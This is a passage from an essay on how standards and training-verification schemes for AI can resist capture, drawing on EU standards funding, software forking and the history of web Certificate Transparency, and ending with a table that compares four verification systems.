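Public money can pay for standards work by people who have no developer as a client. On average, the EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 a year for its standards work, and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million. These sums cover all subjects, not just AI. Assuming each person costs €100,000 a year, the trade unions' grant pays for fewer than four people. Even so, another EU-funded group, Small Business Standards, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management.

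Governments can also write technical rules themselves. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal for a twin-track system, in which the European Commission could issue specifications after a more open public process. The Commission can already issue such specifications for AI. In February it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if JTC 21's standards proved inadequate. That possibility may make companies on the committee more willing to compromise.

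Public funding has its own risk of capture. A government may choose a lenient test to help its country's AI companies, or use inspections to obtain a foreign competitor's secrets. An international benchmark would be safer if several governments with different interests funded it.

### The right to copy and the ability to check

If a company takes over a project with an open licence, users can copy the last acceptable version and continue without the company, which programmers call forking. When HashiCorp put its popular infrastructure software Terraform under a more restrictive licence in 2023, other companies forked the last open version. The Linux Foundation took in the new project, OpenTofu, within weeks.

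The licence has to cover patents as well as text and code. Apache 2.0, which MLCommons uses for the MLPerf code, includes a patent licence from each contributor. The Creative Commons licence on the first version of TRACE excludes patents, so anyone who built a product from a copy of that text would need a separate patent promise.

Even under a perfect licence, a forked leaderboard starts without the original's users, signing keys or secret test cases. If a law names the original standard, following a fork of it brings no legal benefit. The threat to leave for a fork is most credible when many people can maintain it and verifiers are free to accept either version.

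Checks that need little computing power reduce the need to trust an institution. If any university can repeat an audit, a captured foundation can't hide a false result for long. A verifier can check a Training Witnesses record on one core of an ordinary processor. Donaghy and colleagues designed their software so that a person with a laptop can replay one step of OPEN-1B.

However, a check that takes the verifier little computation may depend on something the verifier can't inspect, such as the disguised attestation program on the trainer's machine in Training Witnesses. OPEN-1B avoids this by letting verifiers repeat the computation, but this is hard to do on small machines. If a laptop were 100 times slower than an H100, a typical step would take it about a day. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would not fit in the laptop's memory, because its weights alone take up 810 gigabytes.

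### The precedent of web certificates

The web already uses several of these safeguards. When someone visits their bank's website, the site sends a certificate that links the bank's web address to a public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many such authorities, and traditionally they accepted a certificate for any website if any one of those authorities had signed it.

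In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency. Before a certificate goes into use, the authority normally submits it to public logs. As with Sigstore's logs, nobody can delete entries undetected. Chrome and other major browsers reject certificates that lack signed receipts from enough logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

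That is how Google discovered in 2015 that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. After further problems came to light, Google and Mozilla announced in 2017 that their browsers would gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

Certificate authorities had to take the evidence in the logs seriously because browser makers could make their certificates worthless. Training verification needs someone with similar power. For example, cloud companies could refuse to host models without a valid record, or insurers could refuse to cover them. Whoever holds this power must also be willing to use it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a challenge inspection.

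Certificate Transparency also moved power to the browser makers. Google makes Chrome, which accounts for roughly two thirds of web browsing, and also runs logs and issues certificates. Until 2022, Chrome's rules normally required a receipt from one of Google's own logs. In 2019, certificate authorities voted down a proposal to limit new certificates to about 13 months. Apple announced the same limit for its browser the following year, and the authorities had to comply for their certificates to work on iPhones.

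That change probably made the web safer, but it shows that one company could overrule a vote. In AI, the companies best placed to refuse unverified models include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power and also develop models. If they decided which models to accept, they would be judging their own models as well as their competitors'.

Google could recognise the false certificate immediately because it was for Google's own website and Google had not requested it. But usually nobody outside the company that trained a model can recognise a false training record this way, so someone would still have to check the computation.

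### Applying the safeguards to four systems

The table applies the safeguards to the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS), a speed contest and two ways of checking a training run.

| Safeguard | OMS | MLPerf Training | Training Witnesses | OPEN-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent implementations | possible from the public specification | submitters can rewrite the reference code | blocked by the disguised program and its key | blocked while RepOps is proprietary |
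| Several roots of trust | publishers can choose among several, but one signature is enough | none; rivals review the submitter's logs | one main key | no key needed; verifiers rely on RepOps |
| Secret test cases with several custodians | not needed to compare hashes | none; data and models are known | none; random replay is harder to predict | not needed if verifiers replay every step |
| Funding caps and recusal | a Google employee chairs the working group | submitters can vote on their own results | its two developers decide | Gensyn decides |
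| Right to fork | yes | yes for the code, but not the MLPerf name | a copy would need its own trusted key | yes for data and checkpoints, no for RepOps |
| Cheap checks | yes | no; confirming the speed takes the same kind of chips | yes, one processor core | yes for single steps, no for the whole run |
| Public money | no; companies pay | no; member companies pay | no; developed at Microsoft Research | no; Gensyn pays |

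OMS is the hardest of the four to capture, mainly because it does so little. Anyone can compare hashes, and a company that dislikes the official software can write its own. But whoever decides which signatures count could still gain control. If a large hosting site accepted only signatures from a few approved companies, small publishers would depend on those companies even though the format is open.

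MLPerf's main protection against capture is competition among its members. If MLCommons used MLPerf's procedure for claims about training data, it would need reviewers from outside the industry and should not let developers vote on their own cases.

Training Witnesses depends most on a single point of control, because verifiers have to trust Liu and Sharma's key. The slower cryptographic version that their theorem assumes would remove that need. Until that version is practical, several organisations could each run the attestation program with a separate key, and a verifier could require records from two of them.

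A public specification of RepOps would be the most useful change for OPEN-1B. A public institute could then pay the roughly $55,000 for a full replay and run it with software that Gensyn had not written. Gensyn could still keep its own code private and sell a faster version.
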